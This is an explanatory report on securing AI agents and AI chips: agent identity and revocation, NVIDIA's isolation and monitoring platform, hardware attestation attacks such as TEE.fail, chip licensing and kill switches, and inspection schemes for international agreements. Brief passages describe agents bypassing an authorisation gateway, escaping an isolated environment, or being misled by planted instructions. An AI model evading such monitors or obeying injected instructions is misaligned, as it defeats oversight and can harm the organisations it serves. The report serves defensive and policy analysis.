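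Federation limits the damage from one stolen key, because each certificate authority (CA) can vouch only for its own organisation's agents. But revocation is easier with a central gateway, where an administrator changes one setting and every later request fails. If a thief steals a CA key in a federation of eight universities, each of the other seven has to learn of the theft and stop accepting the key. Suppose each independently has a 95% chance of doing so within a day. The chance that all seven do is 0.95⁷, or 70%. With 100 universities it is 0.95⁹⁹, or 0.6%, so at least one would almost certainly still accept the thief's false agents after a day.

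ATI's researchers recognise this difficulty but did not build a way to distribute revocations or measure how long recovery takes. In their test of a compromised partner, the other university had already revoked it, so the test did not cover distributing the revocation. Certificates that last only minutes would reduce the harm from an agent's stolen key, but a thief with the CA's key could keep issuing new certificates.

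In *Mandato*, Racioppi (2026) proposes a central proxy that checks each of an agent's actions against a signed mandate. The proxy refuses every action if its list of revoked mandates is older than a set limit. With a one-hour limit, a revoked mandate could work for about an hour at most, but anyone who can interrupt the updates for that long can stop every agent. Racioppi has published a test plan but no results, and leaves revocation between organisations as an open question.

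### NVIDIA's Open Agent Safety Platform

Companies can already buy or install some of these protections. On 28 September 2026 the chip maker NVIDIA launched its Open Agent Safety Platform, which combines open-source software with a reference design for hardware. NVIDIA (2026) describes it as "a safety enforcement layer spanning software and hardware". Mchunu (2026), in *After the Breakouts, Nvidia Opens a Hardware-Backed Safety Platform*, explains its two main parts:

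- OpenShell, the software, runs each agent in an isolated environment, traces what it does and enforces rules about the files, credentials, tools and network addresses it may use.
- Sentry, a monitor, runs on a separate processor, NVIDIA's BlueField-4, where the agent can neither see it nor switch it off. It can quarantine an agent within milliseconds.

In October NVIDIA (2026) added that Sentry also governs agents' requests for access. Running the monitor on separate hardware addresses a weakness of aiAuthZ, whose gateway an agent could bypass with its built-in tools. BlueField processors handle a server's network traffic, so an agent that escaped its isolated environment would presumably still have to send its data past Sentry.

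Sentry doesn't remove the misled-signer problem. If the rules allow an agent to pay suppliers, a payment caused by a planted instruction may look normal. Even a response within milliseconds is too late if the harmful act is a single signature that has already been sent. Sambrook and Sovio point out that NVIDIA published no prompt-injection test for NemoClaw, an earlier tool for isolating agents. Such a test would be the most useful evidence about the new platform.

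NVIDIA's *How to Govern Autonomous Agents in Enterprise AI Factories* describes a related design that relies more on people. In its managed workspaces, a person must approve every action that changes something. A later phase adds OpenShell, signed security policies and intermediaries that keep passwords away from the agent. Requiring approval for every change is simple to enforce, but a busy agent could produce hundreds of requests a day. The hardware keystore reduces this burden by requiring no further approval for documents that somebody has registered in advance.

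### Standards for agent identity

Organisations can check one another's agents only if they agree on credential formats, and most of the relevant standards are still drafts. ATI uses draft token formats from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards. Another IETF draft lets a company's login system decide which applications an agent may reach. Ganesan reports that login providers have adopted this second draft for agents, but notes that it gives the receiving service no evidence about how the agent's key is stored. The drafts are more developed for identifying an agent than for showing that a person wanted a particular action.

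Everyday practice lags behind even the drafts. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, in which 53% relied on fixed keys or access tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth, the usual standard for limited, expiring permissions.

In the United States, NIST is working on guidance through its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE). A draft concept paper from February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), outlined a possible project to apply existing identity standards to agents. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the paper concerns how organisations should identify and control agents that act with little human supervision.

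The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the announcement of a November talk by Galluzzo (2026), one of the paper's authors. The project's page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI", for "Super Intelligence", replaces the paper's "AI"), now has a summary of the comments, and NCCoE is inviting more on a rolling basis. NCCoE is still deciding whether to build a demonstration system or publish something else, and has not yet drafted a project description, so detailed guidance probably won't appear soon.

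## Keys inside AI chips: attestation, licences and the question of who holds the master key

Agent Trust Infrastructure works only if machines accurately report which software they are running. The usual evidence is attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about itself with its own key. Researchers and legislators want to use such keys to check what AI chips are doing and where they are. Some proposals would also make a chip stop working unless an authority keeps renewing its licence.

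Keys inside chips are harder to protect than the keys in the earlier cases. Microsoft and ICANN had strong reasons to keep their signing keys safe, but a data centre operator who wants to deceive an overseer has a motive to extract the key and has the chip on site.

### How a chip vouches for its software

Suppose a company tells a regulator that its public chatbot runs the same model that passed a safety test. The regulator could check this in five steps:

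1. At the factory, the manufacturer gives each chip its own private key and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the server starts, the chip hashes the software that it loads. Engineers call this hash a measurement.
3. The regulator sends the chip a random number, so that the company can't answer with an old report.
4. The chip signs a report that contains the measurement and the random number.
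5. The regulator checks the signature, follows the certificate up to the manufacturer's root key, and compares the measurement with that of the approved software.

If the approved software also hashes the model's files and adds the hash to the report, the regulator can confirm that the files match the tested model without seeing the model.

Attestation usually comes with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of the chip whose memory is encrypted. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) explains that a TEE can keep a cloud provider from seeing a customer's data. A TEE can also give the customer signed evidence that the provider ran the right code.

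For a training run, the software could record hashes of the code, the data and the model at each stage. An overseer could later ask for the originals, compare them with the hashes and test whether they met the rules. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides an overseer's work into four tasks: confirming that models and their outputs came about as declared, confirming that they have the required properties, accounting for all the computing in known data centres, and finding hidden data centres. Attestation helps most with the first two. It can't reveal a hidden data centre, because chips that nobody knows about send no reports. A matching measurement also doesn't show that the approved software was safe.

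The damage from a stolen key depends on the key's place in the chain of trust. A thief with one chip's key can make that chip appear to be running any software, and can give its identity to other machines until somebody notices the duplicates. A thief with the manufacturer's root key, which is a trust anchor, could certify any number of chips that don't exist.

### The hardware attacks of 2025

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on TEEs: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. In each, the attacker connects a small device inside the server. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the first two affect only an older generation of its server processors, which use DDR4 memory. TEE.fail, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue, also works on newer servers with DDR5 memory.

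TEE.fail exposed attestation keys, which processors use to sign their reports. Some of the keys came from fully updated machines that passed every official check. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the equipment costs under $1,000. The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system, and the attack takes about three minutes, according to Schneier's article.

The researchers took the keys from Intel and AMD processors, but the theft also undermines NVIDIA's protection for AI chips, because that protection relies on a TEE in the server's main processor. SecurityWeek reports that an attacker with a stolen key can run AI workloads without a TEE and still pass NVIDIA's attestation. In the chatbot example, the company could run an untested model and send the regulator a valid report about the tested one.

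Intel replied that its technology is not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind. AMD plans no fix for the same reason, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

This position is defensible for ordinary cloud computing, where the provider wants to keep intruders away from its servers. It doesn't cover the case that matters most to an overseer, in which the operator attacks its own machines. The operator can open them whenever it likes and already controls their operating systems. A manufacturer can revoke a chip's certificate, but only after learning that someone has copied the key, and a cheating operator has no reason to reveal this.

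Attestation from current commercial hardware is therefore useful evidence about an operator the overseer already mostly trusts. To use it against an operator determined to cheat, the overseer would also have to control physical access to the servers.

### A chip that needs a new licence every 30 days

A licensing scheme would let an authority control whether a chip works, as well as get information about it. The chip stores the authority's public key and works only while it has an unexpired licence that names that chip and carries the authority's signature. To enforce the expiry date, the chip also needs a clock that its owner can't turn back.

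Suppose 100,000 chips each need a new licence every 30 days, with renewals spread evenly over that period. Before each renewal, the authority checks that the chip is where it should be and that its owner has followed the rules. The table compares three failures. The last affects a single operator with 20,000 chips.

| What happens to the licensing key | What operators notice | After 15 days | After 30 days |
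|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody steals a copy | Nothing | All licensed chips work, and so do any that the thief licenses | The same |
| The authority loses it | Renewals fail at once | 50,000 chips have stopped | All 100,000 have stopped |
| The authority withholds renewals from one operator | That operator's renewals fail | 10,000 chips have stopped | 20,000 have stopped and 80,000 still work |

**A stolen key** is the hardest of the three to notice, because no chip stops working. The thief can license smuggled chips that the authority would have refused. The 30-day limit doesn't prevent this, since the thief can sign a new licence every month.

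Replacing a stolen key helps only with operators who cooperate. The authority could send a new public key with the next round of licences, and every honest operator's chips would switch within a month. The thief's customers would never install the new key, so their chips would keep accepting the old one for as long as the hardware lasted. Microsoft could stop the misuse of its stolen key by changing its own mail servers, but the authority would not own most of the chips that rely on its key.

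If the authority loses its key, about 3,300 chips stop each day as their licences expire. If operators renewed every 15 days instead of waiting for the last day, every chip would have at least 15 days left on its licence when the key was lost, and the authority would have that long to recover. The authority could also keep a spare key in another safe, with the public half already stored in the chips. This would prevent the outage but give thieves a second key to steal.

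A chip stops working when its licence is withheld, whether the authority has caught a smuggler, a government is putting pressure on a rival during a trade dispute, or an extortionist has taken over the approval process. A log of refusals would help the operator prove what had happened, but wouldn't restart the chips. Longer licences would give operators more time to find a remedy, but would also let smugglers use their chips for longer.

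Splitting the licensing key among several holders reduces the risk of theft, but it matters how many of them must sign. If any three of five holders can sign, as with Sigstore's root keys, and each has a 5% chance of being compromised, the risk of false licences is about 0.12%, and so is the risk that compromised holders block a genuine one. If all five must sign, the risk of false licences falls to 0.00003%, but the risk of a genuine licence being blocked rises to 23%. Rival governments might well insist on unanimity so that nobody could license chips without their consent. This would be dangerous if chips needed the licence to keep running, because any one holder could then stop them all.

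### FlexHEG: rules enforced next to the chip

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) are a broader proposal, in which a small "guarantee processor" would sit beside the AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure that would disable the device if somebody tried to open it. The processor could prove what the AI chip had done and commit the chip to future limits, such as a rule against training a model above a certain size before safety tests. The rules could change by agreement, so countries would not need new hardware for each treaty.

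*Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the last of three reports commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, examines whether rival countries could trust such a device. Aarne and Petrie expect the first versions to be improvised and perhaps not good enough for international use, and they discuss three ways to arrive at a trusted design.

Countries could quickly adapt an existing security chip, but commercial designers work under time pressure and plan for weaker attackers than a foreign intelligence service. Open-source designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra allow more scrutiny, though a country may still fear that a designer hid a weakness on purpose. Aarne and Petrie cite long-standing speculation that the NSA hid weaknesses in two US encryption standards.

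Countries could design the device together from the beginning and require every choice to be justified openly, which would make it harder to slip in a hidden weakness. Aarne and Petrie think this approach would especially suit the enclosure, because physical protection is harder to verify mathematically than software or chip logic.

If countries can't cooperate that closely, two rival blocs could each build a guarantee processor to the same specification. Both processors would examine everything, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A back door in one would be of little use for cheating, because the other would still produce the correct output. The blocs would still have to trust the enclosure around the part that compares the outputs. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting two enclosures, each made by a different bloc.

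This arrangement prevents either bloc from secretly permitting something, but it seems to make blocking easier. A bloc could hide a trigger in its own processor and use it as a kill switch. The trigger would make the processor give a wrong answer, and the mismatch would lock the other bloc's chips.

Factories need supervision as well. Among other measures, Aarne and Petrie propose taking about one finished device in 1,000 for detailed testing. If an attacker slips n compromised devices into production, the chance that the inspectors pick at least one is

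1 − 0.999ⁿ.

Assuming that the test recognises every compromised device it examines, the chance of finding at least one is 0.1% if a single device is compromised, 63% if 1,000 are and 95% if 3,000 are. Sampling works against an attacker who needs thousands of altered chips to train a large model in secret. It does little against theft of a finished model, for which Aarne and Petrie think one compromised device might be enough. They also propose allocating devices to customers at random, so that an attacker who altered a few couldn't choose where they went.

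FlexHEG does not have to include a licence that stops the chip. In their appendix, Aarne and Petrie consider letting approvers change the rules by consensus or by a supermajority, with baseline rules as a fallback. This seems much safer than a licence that runs out, because if the approvers quarrelled or lost their keys, the chips could continue under basic rules that everybody had accepted in advance.

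### NVIDIA's objection, and the replies to it

In August 2025, NVIDIA argued under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." that a built-in kill switch creates a single weakness for attackers. If a friendly government can use it to disable chips, so can anyone who steals the key or finds a flaw.

Failures at other authorities support NVIDIA's worry. Storm-0558 used a Microsoft key that should have been retired, and eMudhra produced useless keys inside certified hardware. A switch in AI chips could do more damage than either, because hospitals, banks and laboratories might all depend on the same model of chip. Engineers also can't patch a fault in the silicon, so a serious one could last until customers replaced the chips.

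Proponents of hardware controls have three main answers. The first is to involve several key holders. Baker and colleagues advise caution about any verification tool that can also enforce rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve each enforcement action. This helps against a single thief or dishonest official, but not if a flaw in the chip lets an attacker skip the signature check, or if all the holders rely on the same false information, as Bybit's executives did.

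The second is to limit what the mechanism can do. A mechanism that can only report a chip's location can't shut the chip down, whoever has the key. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* uses this argument to defend a bill before the US Congress. It quotes a clause that rules out reading the bill as requiring features that hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The fund overstates this clause when it says that the bill forbids kill switches. The law would not require one, but a manufacturer could still choose to build one.

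The third answer is to publish the chip's design so that independent experts can look for back doors. But they can't tell from the design whether a factory built the chip correctly or whether the holder of the signing key will behave well.

Together, the answers are convincing for functions that only report. A stolen key would then let smugglers lie about their chips, which would undermine export controls but harm nobody else. The answers are less convincing for a licence that stops chips, because a single failure could disrupt every licensed data centre. Proponents can fairly add that manufacturers already have considerable power over their chips because they sign the firmware. But someone who stole a firmware signing key would still have to get customers to install the malicious version, whereas an expiring licence stops a chip if nobody renews it.

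### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, the bill that the fund defends, is aimed at smuggling and would require a way to check whether exported AI chips have ended up in a forbidden country. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists several acceptable mechanisms: regular audits or inventories at the customer's site, certification by a US-based company that controls the chips, and "ping-based" location checks.

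In a ping-based check, a trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its key, and the server uses the response time to calculate how far away the chip can be. Suppose a server in Singapore gets the reply after 4 milliseconds. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the round trip is at most 1,200 kilometres and the chip must be within 600 kilometres. In optical fibre, where light is slower, the limit is about 400 kilometres. A slow network can make a chip seem further away than it is, but nothing can make it seem closer. A fast reply therefore shows that the chip is in a permitted region, while a slow one is only a reason to investigate.

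*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a commentary that supports the bill, reports that the method has worked in demonstrations on NVIDIA's H100 chips. The method fails if a smuggler extracts the chip's key. A computer in Singapore could then sign replies for a chip in Shanghai, and the timing of the replies would suggest that the chip was in Singapore.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said that NVIDIA's representatives had told him in technical discussions that the company could track its chips, though they never put this in writing (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). NVIDIA did not respond to requests for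 comment.

On 30 November NVIDIA moved closer to Foster's version by announcing that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips must use Fleet Intelligence. Customers use this tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for US government audits, and it already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's view that the wider programme is a shift from NVIDIA's past opposition to tighter controls. The announcement is still consistent with the objection to kill switches, because the company describes a tool for checking chips, not for stopping them.

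The bill is now close to becoming law. Congressional leaders agreed to attach it and two other export bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. One of those two would ban sales of NVIDIA's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Negotiators published the text of the defence bill on 8 December. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reported the next day that the defence bill was going to the House Rules Committee and then to both chambers for final votes.

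If the final text of the Chip Security Act resembles the version that a House committee passed in March, its effect will depend largely on the Commerce Department. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the department could choose which mechanism to require and would have up to a year to do so. The March version also calls for "periodic" inspections, but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, rightly objects that owners could move smuggled chips before the inspectors arrived. Random visits would also partly make up for the weakness of location checks, because inspectors could see whether the chips were there without relying on a signature.

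### Checking a rival without a shared authority

China is unlikely to accept attestations that rely on an American company's root key as proof of what American data centres are doing, or to let an American authority license Chinese chips. An agreement between the two countries would need evidence that each could check for itself.

Baker and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation RAND, propose six layers of verification. They cover projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, and leave smaller ones alone:

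| Layer | What it does | What the checking side still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Record what the chips have run | The chips' designers, factories and keys |
| Network taps | Intercept data between chips and compare it with declared use | The taps, and the computers that analyse the data |
| Analogue sensors | Measure power use, for example, to see whether declared work accounts for it | The sensors, and the computers that rerun samples of the work |
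| Whistleblower programmes | Let staff report violations | That some insiders know, and that they will speak |
| Interviews with staff | Look for inconsistent accounts | That accomplices can't all lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Searches independently for violations | Each country's own sources |

Each complete layer is meant to detect violations without the others. If each layer independently missed 50% of violations, only 1.6% would escape all six. But Baker and colleagues describe the layers as "largely" independent, and some share parts. The taps and the sensors both need trusted computers for the analysis. If corrupting those computers always let an attacker past both layers together, the two would count as one, and the share of violations that escaped would double to 3.1%.

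The layers are also at very different stages of development. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology and could start soon, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues expect that countries could get around the technical layers until research progresses substantially. They also warn that verification could expose secrets and concentrate power if left unrestrained.

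In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya abandons the idea of relying on chips that both sides trust. Nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rivals could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. Other researchers have hidden a malicious function in a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon. The change added no circuits and was nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope.

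Cankaya's system separates collecting evidence from judging it. Suppose that the United States is checking a Chinese data centre:

1. A glass splitter copies the traffic between the AI servers and the outside world. One copy goes to an American device called a tap.
2. The tap hashes the traffic and sends out only the hashes. China sees the same output and recomputes it to confirm that the tap isn't leaking secrets.
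3. China keeps the original data on its own premises.
4. Later, the United States picks some of the hashes at random, and China puts the matching data into an isolated room inside the data centre.
5. In that room, each country's own computers check the data against the hashes, rerun the AI computation and test whether it broke the rules. A result leaves the room only if both agree.

The hashes commit China to a record before it knows which parts the United States will ask about, so the United States needs to check only a small random share of tasks. If one task in 10,000 broke the rules and the United States checked 50,000 tasks, the chance of catching at least one violation would be 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. Cankaya argues that this deters a country that wants to cheat in secret, since being caught once is enough to expose it. The scheme also allows the United States to recheck old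 records with better software.

The system has no master key that could disable the chips or approve a false record for both sides. Each country has to trust its own computers. Both have to trust the splitters and one-way links, which are simple enough to inspect, and the guards who make sure nobody reroutes a cable. Cankaya suggests choosing guards from varied backgrounds and having them watch one another. Tamper-evident seals and hardware keys can help, but the system never relies on them alone.

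The physical approach solves the problem that TEE.fail exposed, because it is designed for cases where a server's owner tries to tamper with it. But it requires people and equipment at every monitored site. Cankaya thinks that, to be politically acceptable, it has to cost less than 10% as much as the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. The system covers only data centres that inspectors know about, so countries would still need intelligence work to find hidden ones.

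The tap also monitors only the data that passes through it. Large AI systems exchange far more data internally than they send outside, and tapping those faster internal links would be expensive. Cankaya therefore has to assume that the servers have no other route to the outside, so the draft also proposes sensors to detect radio and sound signals.

A hash may fail to match because somebody cheated, but also because a cosmic ray flipped a bit or the software made a mistake. If countries treated every mismatch as a violation, the agreement would soon collapse, and if they excused too many, cheats could pass off violations as faults. Cankaya wants both sides to measure the normal error rate in advance and agree on how to investigate mismatches beyond that rate, but has not yet worked out the procedure.
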